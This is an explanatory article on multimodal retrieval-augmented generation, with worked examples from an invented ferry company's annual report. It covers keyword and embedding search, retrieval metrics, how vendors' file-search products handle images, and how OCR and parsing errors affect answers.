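# Multimodal retrieval for language models: finding and using evidence in text, images, tables and documents

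## Retrieval for language models: the basic parts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The documents can be anything the system's operator has collected, such as encyclopedia articles, contracts, scanned letters or slide decks. Most RAG systems search only text. Multimodal retrieval is the attempt to find and use evidence in other forms too, called modalities, such as page images, charts, photographs and tables.

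A language model can answer many questions without any documents because training stores much factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge is hard to revise, stops at the date of the training data, and leaves out private documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, tested whether new documents alone could update a system's answers. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each office, once using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once using a 2018 copy. When the copy matched the year in question, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong copy, it got 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders right. The model wasn't retrained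 between tests, so the correct answers depended mostly on the documents. However, the model that wrote the answers had only 400 million parameters, and larger models have more stored knowledge to draw on.

Search is needed because a language model can often read a single report in full, but not an archive. Models read in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Each model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. In *Scaling Beyond Context*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of three document collections that researchers use for testing, assuming about 1,000 tokens for each page image. The collections ranged from 21 million to 206 million tokens, while typical model limits were 128,000 to 1 million.

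### One annual report, three questions

Later sections will return to an invented company, Calder Ferries, and its 120-page annual report for 2025. Here are three questions a reader might try to answer from the report.

- Why did Calder close its Port Ellery terminal? A sentence on page 14 has the answer: "We gave up Port Ellery in March, when the harbour authority ended our lease."
- How much did Calder spend on fuel in 2024? The answer is one cell of a table on page 62, where the row "Fuel" meets the column "2024". The cell reads 41.3, and a line above the table gives the unit, millions of pounds.
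- In which quarter of 2025 did the northern routes carry more passengers than the southern routes? Only a bar chart on page 23 shows this. It has two coloured bars for each quarter and a legend, but no numbers on the bars. In the third quarter the northern bar is the taller one. No sentence or table repeats the information.

Software that extracts text from the report will recover the sentence. It will probably also recover the number 41.3, but perhaps without the row and column that give it meaning. From the chart it will recover the title, the names of the quarters and the legend, which may be enough to find the page but not to answer the question. A model could describe the chart in words beforehand, but Zhang (2026), in *Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG*, warns that free-text summaries of charts and tables often lose numerical precision or the relations between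 their parts.

### From document to answer

A RAG system prepares its documents, indexes them, searches the index, reranks what it finds and then answers.

Preparation usually means extracting the text and cutting it into pieces that the search can rank separately. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Decisions at this stage are easy to overlook, and later stages cannot undo them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues started from, and their cleaning step removed tables, infoboxes and lists before any search. The same step would delete the answer to Calder's fuel question.

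Indexing stores every piece once, ahead of time, in a form that a computer can search quickly. When a question arrives, the search scores the stored pieces against it and returns the best k, where k might be 5 or 100.

A slower model, called a reranker, may then reorder those first results. The first search is faster because it compares the question with documents the system has already processed. A reranker reads the question and one candidate document together, so it can relate a particular word in one to a particular detail in the other, but it has to process every pair from scratch. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reranker from Alibaba that makes a yes-or-no judgement on each document. The more probable "yes" is as the model's next word, the higher the document ranks.

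In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter search model picked 100 candidates and rerankers reordered them. On ViDoRe v3, a test of finding document pages, an 8-billion-parameter reranker raised the score from 52.9 to 66.7. A reranker no larger than the search model reached 60.8, so part of the gain comes from the larger reranker's size. On the image-retrieval part of another test, the small reranker lowered the score slightly, from 74.8 to 74.0. A reranker also cannot recover a page that the first search ranked below the top 100.

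In the last step, the language model receives the question and the retrieved material, often one after the other, and writes an answer. Ideally, the answer is grounded, which here means that the supplied evidence supports it. ("Checking that an answer rests on its evidence" covers a second sense of grounding, pointing to where the evidence is.) A correct answer is not necessarily grounded. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer.

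### Keyword search

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and is still the baseline that new methods have to beat. It adds to a document's score for each word of the question that the document contains. Rare words add more. In the Calder report, "Ellery" adds a lot because it appears on only a handful of pages, while "Calder" adds almost nothing because it appears on nearly all of them. Repeating a word also raises the score, but with diminishing returns. At a common setting, ten mentions on a page of average length add only about twice as much as one. The formula also adjusts for length, because a long document will contain more of any word just by being long.

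BM25 needs no training and is very good at finding names, product codes and exact phrases, but it matches words without regard to their meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered in a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron". The Calder report is a milder case. The word "close" in the question doesn't match "gave up" in the report, but BM25 would still find the report by the name of the port.

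### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, produced by a model (an encoder) so that similar items get similar lists. Search then becomes geometry. The system embeds every passage in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and looks for the passages whose lists point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity:

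$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the document. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

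Real embeddings contain many numbers (Karpukhin and colleagues used 768, and the larger of Li and colleagues' models produces 4,096), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the Port Ellery question has the embedding (4, 3), the passage about the lease (3, 4), and a passage about directors' pay (−3, 4). All three have length 5, so the bottom line of the formula is 5×5 = 25 for both passages. For the lease passage, the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the directors' pay passage, the top line is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the lease passage ranks first. Doubling the lease passage's embedding to (6, 8) would leave its cosine at 0.96, because only the direction matters. Some systems use the top line alone, called the dot product, and doubling the embedding would double that score.

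Single-vector retrieval uses one embedding for each passage or page. The section "Searching images of pages" covers late interaction, which keeps many embeddings per page.

Whether embeddings work better than keyword search depends a good deal on who is asking. In 2020 Karpukhin and colleagues compared their embedding retriever with BM25, a keyword search method, on five sets of questions, counting how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, embeddings won by 78.4% to 59.1%. On SQuAD, whose questions were written by annotators looking at the passage, BM25 won by 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the annotators reused the passage's own words, which favors keyword search. They also point out that SQuAD draws on only about 500 articles. Adding the two methods' scores gave the best result on SQuAD, 71.5%.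 Someone who has never opened the Calder report will phrase questions about it differently from the accountant who wrote it.

### How training shapes the embeddings

An untrained encoder has no reason to place "close" near "gave up". Contrastive training teaches it to do so from examples of matching pairs, say a question and the passage that answers it. Each training step pulls the two members of a pair together and pushes non-matching items away. The most common way of scoring this is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE. In its basic form for retrieval it reads:

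$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(q,d_k^{-})/\tau}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for one question, and log is the natural logarithm.
- $q$ is the embedding of the question, and $d^{+}$ that of the document that matches it.
- $d_k^{-}$ is the embedding of the k-th non-matching document, or negative, and $K$ is the number of negatives.
- $s$ is the similarity, usually the cosine.
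- $\tau$ is the temperature, a small positive number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count.
- $e$ is the constant 2.718….

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right document out of all the candidates. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0.

If the lease passage has a similarity of 0.96 and the temperature is 0.1, a single negative with similarity 0 gives a fraction of 0.9999 and a loss near zero, so the encoder learns almost nothing from the comparison. If the negative's similarity is 0.90 instead, the fraction falls to 0.65 and the loss rises to 0.44. The encoder learns mostly from near misses like this, so people who build retrievers make an effort to find them.

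Most negatives take no extra work to find, because training handles examples in batches and the passages that belong to the other questions in a batch can serve as negatives for each question. Karpukhin and colleagues used batches of 128 and added, for each question, one passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Some supposed negatives may actually be good matches that nobody marked. Li and colleagues guard against this by ignoring any negative whose similarity to the question exceeds the true match's by more than 0.1.

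### Images in the same space

The formula also works for pairs that combine an image with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applied it to 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Their model, OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders end by converting their output into a list of the same size, so that cosine similarity can compare an image with a sentence. They trained the model to match each image with its text, and each text with its image, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch therefore contained 32,768 true pairings and more than a billion false ones. Radford and colleagues had first trained models to predict the words of each caption. Matching captions to images was about four times as efficient as the better of these word-predicting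 versions.

After such training, a typed question can search photographs that have no captions, because the question and the photographs have positions in the same space. Text and images still tend to cluster apart in that space, a modality gap covered in "Ranking text and images in a single list". CLIP was a model for captions, though, and its text encoder stopped at 76 tokens, far short of a page of the Calder report.

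An embedding can find the page with the passenger chart, but somebody still has to read the chart. That is the job of a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts images as well as text. Nearly all of them build on an idea from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*: cut the image into small squares, or patches, and treat each one like a word. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares P pixels on a side, gives

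$$N=\frac{HW}{P^{2}}$$

patches. The model turns the pixels of each patch into an embedding and adds a marker for its position.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has three parts, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025): a vision encoder that processes the patches, a small network that merges each two-by-two block into one visual token, and the language model. The language model receives the visual tokens alongside the word embeddings. An image of 896 by 896 pixels, split into 16 by 16 pixel patches, has 3,136 patches and becomes 784 visual tokens, a figure *VTCBench* (2025) also calculates. For an image of the same size, Google's Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to only 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

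The saving leaves less room for detail in documents. If an A4 page fills that square image, each of Gemma 3's tokens covers about 13 by 19 millimetres of paper, enough to hold both bars for one of Calder's quarters. A token encodes much more than an average colour, so the chart may still be legible, but small differences in bar height are more likely to be lost.

### Scoring a search

In *Ask in Any Modality*, Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025) counted about 60 metrics in research on multimodal RAG. Two of them matter most here for the search step.

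Papers use the name recall@k for two different measures. One is the share of questions with at least some of their evidence among the first k results, which Karpukhin and colleagues measured with k = 20. The other is the share of a question's evidence found in those results. Suppose three pages of the Calder report bear on a question about fuel prices, and the search ranks them second, fifth and fourteenth. At k = 5, the question scores 1 on the first measure and 2/3, or 0.67, on the second. The gap between the two can be large when the evidence is scattered.

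Neither version notices the order within the first k. The metric nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does. It gives each of the first ten results a credit that shrinks with its rank, adds up the credits, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}},\qquad \mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $rel_i$ is 1 if the result at rank i is relevant and 0 if not (some tests use finer grades), and IDCG is the DCG of the perfect ranking. The page in second place adds 1/log₂3 = 0.63, the page in fifth place adds 1/log₂6 = 0.39, and the page in fourteenth place adds nothing, so the DCG is 1.02. A perfect ranking would put the three pages first, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. So nDCG@10 is 1.02/2.13, or 0.48, which many papers would print as 48.

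If the two found pages move up to first and second place, nDCG@10 rises to 0.77 while recall@5 doesn't change. Which metric matters more depends on how many pages the language model receives. If it receives all five, the evidence mainly has to be somewhere among them, but if the budget allows only one or two page images, the order determines whether the model receives the evidence at all.

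## Why most systems search only text, and when that is enough

Text-only retrieval searches an index that contains only text, whatever the original documents looked like. Such an index of the Calder report would leave out the bars of the passenger chart.

*Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that built the Qwen3-VL reranker) surveys more than 200 papers on systems that combine retrieval with reasoning. It says that "most existing Synergized RAG-Reasoning systems remain confined to text-only tasks". The paper uses "synergized" for systems that alternate between searching and reasoning, so that what the model reads in one round shapes what it searches for next. Many people call this agentic search.

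The survey's claim that agentic search is mostly text is probably fair for mid-2025, but the evidence for it is thin. The claim covers only this family of systems and the tasks that researchers set them. It appears in a paragraph on future work and is supported by the survey's own list of benchmarks, not a count of systems. Only two of the 14 benchmarks in the main table allow an image or figure in the input: GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Even this is indirect evidence about retrieval, because the table records what comes with the question, not whether the answer has to be found in an image. The survey also names exceptions, such as MDocAgent, which uses a team of text and image agents to answer questions about documents.

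The survey lists four things that are missing: better grounding and reasoning across text and images, chains of reasoning that can mix the two, agent search tools that return more than text, and a unified retriever. The retriever would be one model that embeds text, images, tables and mixed documents so that a single search covers them all.

Search tools have changed the most since then. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that tools could return images to a model from September 2025, and that web search could return image results alongside text from 9 June 2026. OpenAI's models can also operate a web browser by looking at screenshots. An agent with these tools could open the Calder report and look at the chart on page 23, but it would first need a reason to turn to that page. OpenAI recommends image search for things like product photos and landmarks, and finding those is very different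 from finding one bar chart in an archive of annual reports.

These are release notes from one company, so they show that the tools exist but not how often or how well agents use them. Researchers' priorities may have changed less. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) organises recent work on RAG under efficiency, security, interactivity and complex reasoning, and lists multimodal retrieval among the emerging trends. Agents are no longer confined to text, though they may still work mostly with it.

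### What the hosted products index

Many teams upload their files to a hosted file-search product instead of building their own index. The product prepares and indexes the files and gives the language model a search tool, so the vendor's choices determine which evidence the model can receive.

OpenAI used to list two relevant gaps under "Known Limitations" in *Assistants File Search*. The product could not parse images within documents, including images of charts and tables, and it did not support searching structured files such as CSV. The page's worked example is an assistant for financial analysts that answers questions about companies' annual filings. Text extraction would have covered typed tables in those filings, but not a chart like Calder's.

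That page no longer applies, because OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026 and moved developers to its Responses API. The replacement guide, OpenAI's *File search*, has no list of limitations. It lists PDF, Word, PowerPoint, JSON, plain text and code as supported formats, but not image files, CSV or Excel. It doesn't specify whether images inside a PDF are indexed, and the changelog up to 5 November 2026 doesn't announce that feature. The companion guide, OpenAI's *Retrieval*, describes splitting every file into chunks of 800 tokens and doesn't mention images. The index most likely still holds only text. Developers who need to be sure can test this by uploading a PDF that contains a chart and asking about the chart.

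A model that can read images can still miss a chart if the search covers only text. When a developer attaches a PDF directly to a request, OpenAI sends the model both the extracted text and images of the pages, but for Word and PowerPoint files it sends only the text. The model could therefore see Calder's passenger chart if someone attached the whole report as a PDF, but would probably never see it if it had to search for it. Attaching files isn't possible when the collection is too large.

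ChatGPT has the same split. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* said that PDFs saved as project files or as knowledge for a custom GPT went through "text-only retrieval". ChatGPT could read the images in a PDF attached to a conversation, but only for Enterprise customers. By December, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* no longer limited this to Enterprise. It still warned that images embedded in saved files "may not be included automatically", and it advised users to attach the PDF to the chat to ask about a particular chart.

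In May 2026, Google announced that its Gemini API file search could process images and text together, using an embedding model called Gemini Embedding 2 (Solovyev and Dwivedi, 2026, *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*). In the announcement's example, a creative agency searches its archive for an image by describing the emotional tone it wants in ordinary language. The update also added page numbers to citations.

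According to Google's documentation as of September 2026, its file search doesn't support audio or video. Image files must be PNG or JPEG, and no larger than 4K by 4K pixels. Developers can't combine file search with Google Search in the same request, so an agent that needs both private files and the web has to search them separately. The default embedding model is still text-only, and a developer who wants to search images has to choose the other model when creating the store. Google does accept CSV and Excel files, which aren't on OpenAI's list.

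The documentation explains how to upload separate image files but doesn't specify what happens to a figure inside a PDF, which is the case that matters for an annual report. A developer could test this by uploading the Calder report and asking about the northern routes. If the answer draws on an image, the citation will include an identifier for downloading it.

Microsoft describes a pipeline for Azure AI Search that extracts text and images from a file and offers two ways to make the images searchable. Either a language model describes each image and the system indexes the description as text, or a multimodal embedding model embeds the image directly. Descriptions require a language model call for every image, but they can explain the relationships in a diagram and give the answering model text to quote. Direct embedding needs no language model at indexing time and suits searches for things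 that look alike, but it gives the answering model no text to cite. Microsoft suggests using both, with descriptions for diagrams and flow charts and direct embeddings for product photos and screenshots.

Only one of the three extraction tools that Microsoft offers for this pipeline preserves tables. A team could set up multimodal search that works well on diagrams and still lose the row and column that give Calder's 41.3 its meaning.

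### Why text became the default

People usually give four or five reasons for the dominance of text, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Text search had a long head start, since BM25 came more than twenty years before CLIP. That lead may still matter in 2026 partly because embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a team that wants to switch to a multimodal model has to embed its whole collection again. Until it does, its old text index works as well as before. Defaults add to this advantage. Google's service builds a text index unless the developer changes the embedding setting, which takes one line of code.

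Benchmarks probably also steer researchers toward text-only search. In one survey, 12 of the 14 benchmarks take no images, so a research team that adds image search to its agent will have few benchmarks that could show an improvement. This influence is an inference, and the causation could run the other way, with researchers writing text benchmarks because their systems could handle only text.

Training a document retriever requires questions paired with the pages that answer them. These are much scarcer than pairs of images and captions, which CLIP's training set showed to be plentiful. A chart might have the caption "Passengers by quarter, northern and southern routes", but far fewer people have written questions like "When did the north overtake the south?" and paired them with the right page image. This scarcity plausibly slowed the development of multimodal retrieval, but it should matter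 less now that vision-language models can write such questions.

Image indexes are also larger than text indexes when the search method keeps many embeddings for each page, but not when it keeps only one. The calculation is in "Searching images of pages". It is hard to tell whether storage has put many teams off, and none of the product pages above lists it as a reason for leaving images out.

The last reason is that converting everything to text is often good enough. Among the three vendors, Microsoft's documentation is the best evidence for this, because Microsoft sells both approaches and has less reason to defend either one. For new pipelines, Microsoft's *Tutorial* recommends the extraction tool that generates descriptions of images with AI and extracts tables better. The recommended way to do multimodal search on Azure therefore starts by converting images to text. This is a vendor's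 judgement about what works for typical customers, not a measurement. The section "Converting documents and figures into text" discusses how much the conversion loses.

If that judgement is right, many teams with text-only systems would gain little from anything more elaborate. But this depends on the collection and the questions people ask about it, and a team can measure it for itself.

### Auditing a collection

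The audit takes a sample of questions, a person who can read the documents, and the text search that the team already has.

A sample of two hundred real questions is workable. They should come from people who want to know the answers, not from someone who writes questions with the document open, as SQuAD's annotators did. Search logs are the obvious source, but they are also biased, because people who have learned that the system can't read charts stop asking about charts. It helps to add some questions that staff currently answer by looking in the report themselves.

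Someone labels each question "text", "table" or "figure" after finding the evidence by reading the documents, not by running the search under test. If a fact is in both a chart and a sentence, the label is "text", because text search could find it. "Figure" is for questions that only a figure can answer, like the one about Calder's northern routes. Two kinds of question deserve their own labels if they are common. Some need both a figure and a passage, and count as found only if the search returns both. Others depend on scanned text, which the software receives as an image, and may need only better character recognition.

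Text-only recall should be measured separately for each type of evidence. Recall here counts questions, not pieces of evidence, and k should be the number of results the language model receives. A table or figure should count as found only if the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question. A chunk with only the chart's title and legend doesn't count, even if it comes from the right page.

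Overall recall is then an average of the recalls, weighted by how common each type is:

$$R=\sum_i p_i\,r_i,\qquad G_i=p_i\,(1-r_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of questions of type $i$, $r_i$ is the recall for that type, and $R$ is the overall recall. $G_i$ is how much $R$ would rise if the search became perfect on type $i$ and nothing else changed.

Suppose that 60% of the questions depend on text, 25% on tables and 15% on figures, and that text-only recall is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With 200 questions, the results look like this:

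| Evidence | Questions | Found | Missed | Recall | Most that perfect search could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 120 | 108 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Table | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.075 |
| Figure | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| All | 200 | 149 | 51 | 0.745 | 0.255 |

A recall of 0.2 on figures is terrible for the people asking about them, but their questions are only 15% of the total. Perfect figure search could therefore raise overall recall by at most 0.12, from 0.745 to 0.865. Perfect search of tables and text could add slightly more, 0.135, and a team may be able to get some of that gain from better table extraction or a reranker, without searching images.

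The 0.12 is also an estimate from a small sample. It comes from 24 missed questions out of 200, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.17. That is precise enough to distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one, but not to choose between two projects whose ceilings are 0.12 and 0.10.

No real system reaches the ceiling. If image search raised figure recall from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain would be 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. But the new image results might push some text passages out of the top k. If text recall fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss would be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which would cancel the gain. The audit therefore has to be repeated on the new system for every type, including those the change was not supposed to affect.

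Finding the right chart doesn't guarantee that the model can read it. A team can test this before building anything by giving the model the correct page for each of the 30 figure questions, a setup researchers call oracle context, and counting the right answers. If the model reads only three quarters of the charts correctly, perfect figure search would add about 9 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 12.

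Recording whether the text search found the right page for each missed figure question, as it might for Calder's chart, can also reveal a simpler option than image search. Suppose the search found the right page for 18 of the 30 figure questions, but the text was sufficient for only 6 of them. For the other 12, the system could keep its text index and give the model a picture of the page. Those 12 questions out of 200 are 0.06, or half of the ceiling, with no image search. Microsoft's sample RAG application takes a similar approach. It stores a link to each figure and a searchable caption with the surrounding chunk of text, so a text search can return a picture.

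The analysis so far counts every question equally, which may be wrong. A maintenance engineer's failure to find a wiring diagram may do more harm than ten colleagues' failure to find the holiday policy. If some questions matter more, the shares $p_i$ should be weighted by the harm a miss would cause.

For many collections, searching only text will still be enough. Suppose 95% of the questions about an archive of contracts depend on text, 3% on tables and 2% on figures, with the same recalls as before. Perfect text search would add 0.095 to overall recall, about six times the 0.016 from perfect figure search, so the team should improve its text search first.

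## Converting documents and figures into text

Improving the text that a search engine indexes often improves its results. Annual reports and contracts usually arrive as PDFs, and a program called a parser has to convert them into text before they can be indexed. A PDF exported from a word processor stores its characters, so the parser can copy them. A scan stores only a picture, so the parser has to identify the characters from their shapes, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Many papers use "OCR" for the whole conversion, including tables and charts.

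### From page to chunks

Most parsers start by drawing a box around each region on the page and labeling it as a heading, paragraph, table or figure. The label determines which program processes the region next. If the parser labels Calder's passenger chart as decoration, it never sends the chart to a model that could read it. Other parsers skip the boxes and transcribe the whole page in one pass.

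*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models released up to September 2026, including both designs and general-purpose VLMs, on 1,475 pages. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a realistic capture, such as a phone photo of a printout. Averaged over the three versions, the best model scored 79.7 out of 100 on text, formulas and tables, and the mean across models was 63.8. On average, one-pass parsers did best on text and general VLMs did best on formulas and tables, so no single design is always the right choice.

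Character recognition depends heavily on image quality. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, at 87.2, but fell to 69.1 on the realistic captures. Parsers can also omit text from clean pages. On one, a parser dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of ratings but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores, so a reader couldn't tell from the output that anything was missing. A lost decimal point in Calder's fuel table would be just as hard to notice, and would turn £41.3 million into £413 million. Even perfect character recognition would miss the bars on the chart page because they aren't text.

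The parser then has to put the pieces in reading order. Reading straight across a two-column page joins unrelated half-sentences, and a chart's legend can end up in the middle of a paragraph. Reading order is still a weak point. TeleOCR had the best reading-order score of the 58 models, at 75.1, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the best model overall, scored only 60.4.

Converting a table to text means preserving its rows and columns as well as its characters. Parsers usually write tables in Markdown, a light notation that separates columns with vertical bars, or in HTML, the markup of web pages. Markdown can't express a cell that spans several columns, such as a heading over both "2024" and "2025". HTML can, but it surrounds the numbers with tags. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that HTML tables were harder to retrieve than Markdown tables but easier to answer questions from.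 The best combination of search and language model in the study used Markdown. The models were from 2024, and the larger language model handled awkward formatting better than the smaller ones. The section "Finding and querying tables" covers the alternative of storing tables as data.

For figures, the parser can ask a VLM to describe the image or estimate the data behind it. As part of a larger test, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 768 chart questions from human-corrected text, and scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. Answers scored 32.9 out of 100 when the index held the corrected text, and between 5.8 and 22.9 when it held the output of the six converters they tested. The corrected text contained the answers because the questions were written from it, but the small language models of the time often failed to use it.

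Chart conversion has improved a great deal since then, but very unevenly. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 set-ups on a test that includes full data tables for 1,025 charts. Chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 out of 100. Several set-ups scored badly because their default settings describe a chart without extracting its data. A team could therefore buy a parser that handles charts, keep the default settings, and get an index without the data needed to answer Calder's passenger question.

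The last step cuts the text into chunks. If a boundary separates Calder's fuel table from the line above it, the search may return 41.3 without its unit. If the chart's description becomes a separate chunk, it may lose the year and the company's name. Splitting at headings and table edges helps, as does copying the title, unit and column headings into every chunk that depends on them.

### Holding the search fixed and changing the text

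Text search does badly on pages full of figures, and the cause may be the text used to represent those pages rather than the search method. *Retrieval or Representation?* (Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each search method fixed and changing only the text in its index. It used a test set from *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which each question has one page of evidence and the documents average about 18 pages. The score is the share of questions whose evidence page is among the first five results.

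Asenov and colleagues compared four transcriptions. One was the text that came with the test set, which Adobe's parser had extracted. EasyOCR, an open-source tool, reads characters only. Mistral OCR 3 also annotates figures and tables. The fourth was Ministral 3B, a small VLM with a one-line prompt to write out each image in Markdown. The scores on figure questions, for BM25 and two embedding models, were:

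| Text in the index | BM25 | SBERT | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe extraction | 46.1 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| EasyOCR | 73.1 | 69.7 | 82.8 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | 71.9 | 60.5 | 79.4 |
| Ministral 3B | 77.2 | 63.4 | 87.4 |

BM25 scored 31.1 points higher on text from Ministral 3B than on the Adobe extraction. EasyOCR, which recognizes characters but doesn't describe figures, accounts for 27.0 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the words and numbers printed inside figures, which the Adobe extraction had often replaced with a link to an image file. Asenov and colleagues credit much of the gain to descriptions of figures, but their table suggests otherwise. Compared with EasyOCR, Ministral 3B added 4.1 points for BM25 and 4.6 for BGE-M3, but SBERT scored 6.3 points lower with it.

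The starting score is also low partly because Chen and colleagues kept a figure question only if GPT-4o could not answer it from the Adobe text. This removed many of the questions on which that text would have done well. A team that replaces its parser will probably see a smaller gain on its own questions.

In a second experiment, on 15 languages other than English, BM25's score rose 8.9 points, from 73.9 to 82.8. The gain combines the effects of better transcription and normalisation, which processes words so that different forms match, such as "ferry" and "ferries". Asenov and colleagues chose the best combination for each language using the same scores they reported, which inflates the gain. Their full results show that replacing Adobe's text with Ministral 3B's in every language, and changing nothing else, raises the average by only 3.1 points.

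Much of the remainder comes from Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. BM25 matches words, so it worked poorly until a program split the text into words. That step alone raised the Japanese score from 39.4 to 80.6 with the original Adobe text, and it accounts for 2.7 of the 8.9 points. It makes sense for a team with Japanese documents to check the word splitting before paying for better OCR.

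ColQwen2, a 2024 model that embeds pictures of pages (see "Searching images of pages"), scored 95.6 on the figure questions. Better text cut BM25's gap to ColQwen2 from 49.5 points to 18.4, and BGE-M3 came within 8.2 points. So, as Asenov and colleagues argue, most of image search's apparent advantage over BM25 on these questions came from missing text. Benchmarks that compare a new image model with an old text extraction can therefore overstate the benefit of searching images.

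Better transcription hardly helped text search on table questions, so these results aren't evidence that it catches up with image search. BM25 never scored above 70.9, and BGE-M3 did slightly worse with all three new transcriptions than with the old one, while ColQwen2 scored 89.0. Asenov and colleagues accept that some evidence, such as spatial relations and the shape of a trend, can't be recovered as text. The search task was also easy, since five results out of 18 pages is more than a quarter of the document. Search would be harder in an archive of annual reports, which might contain hundreds of charts titled "Passengers by quarter".

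The experiment also measures only whether the search finds the page, and a transcription can be good enough to find the page but still lead to a wrong answer. One sample that Asenov and colleagues print is a line chart of growth in sales tax. Mistral OCR 3 placed the 7.5% peak in 2014, and Ministral 3B placed it in November 2013. At least one of these dates is wrong, but either transcription would help a search for "sales tax growth" find the page.

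### When the characters are right and the answer is wrong

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, followed conversion errors all the way to the answer. They started from 10,000 business documents and selected 570, deliberately over-representing the kinds that cause trouble. Besides normal documents, there are 11 categories:

- **Hard to see:** watermarks, busy backgrounds, very high resolution, handwriting and historical books.
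- **Hard to lay out:** multiple columns, tables that cross pages, and very wide or very long pages.
- **Meaning or emphasis in the styling:** formatting such as underlining and colour, and changes of font.

Their example of the last group is a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and "$5,000" and written in sixty days and $2,000. The OCR read every character correctly but dropped the strikethroughs, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model's output then attributed the conflicting numbers to drafting errors.

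To find where failures arise, Sun and colleagues compared text from PaddleOCR-VL, one of the stronger parsers, with perfect text. They measured the drop in context recall (whether the retrieved passages contained the evidence) and in the accuracy of the final answers. They found three patterns.

On very wide or long pages, such as Gantt charts and till receipts, both scores fell by 20 to 22 points. The parser had lost or scrambled the evidence, so the search couldn't find it and the model couldn't answer correctly.

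On documents with meaningful formatting, recall fell by 10.6 points and accuracy fell by 41.2. The search usually found the right passage, but the passage had lost the strikethrough or underlining that the answer depended on. A team that measured only recall would miss most of this loss in accuracy.

Both retrieval and answering got worse on multi-column pages and on tables that cross pages. Recall fell by 19.6 points and accuracy by 32.0 on the multi-column pages, and by 11.1 and 22.0 on the tables. The distinction between problems at one stage and problems at both is a matter of degree, since the tables also lost about twice as much accuracy as recall.

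Some conversion errors did little harm to the answers. Averaged over the parsers, watermarked documents scored 80.5% on conversion but 90.2% on answers, presumably because the language model could fill in a few damaged words from the surrounding text. It could not reconstruct a lost table row or a deletion mark this way.

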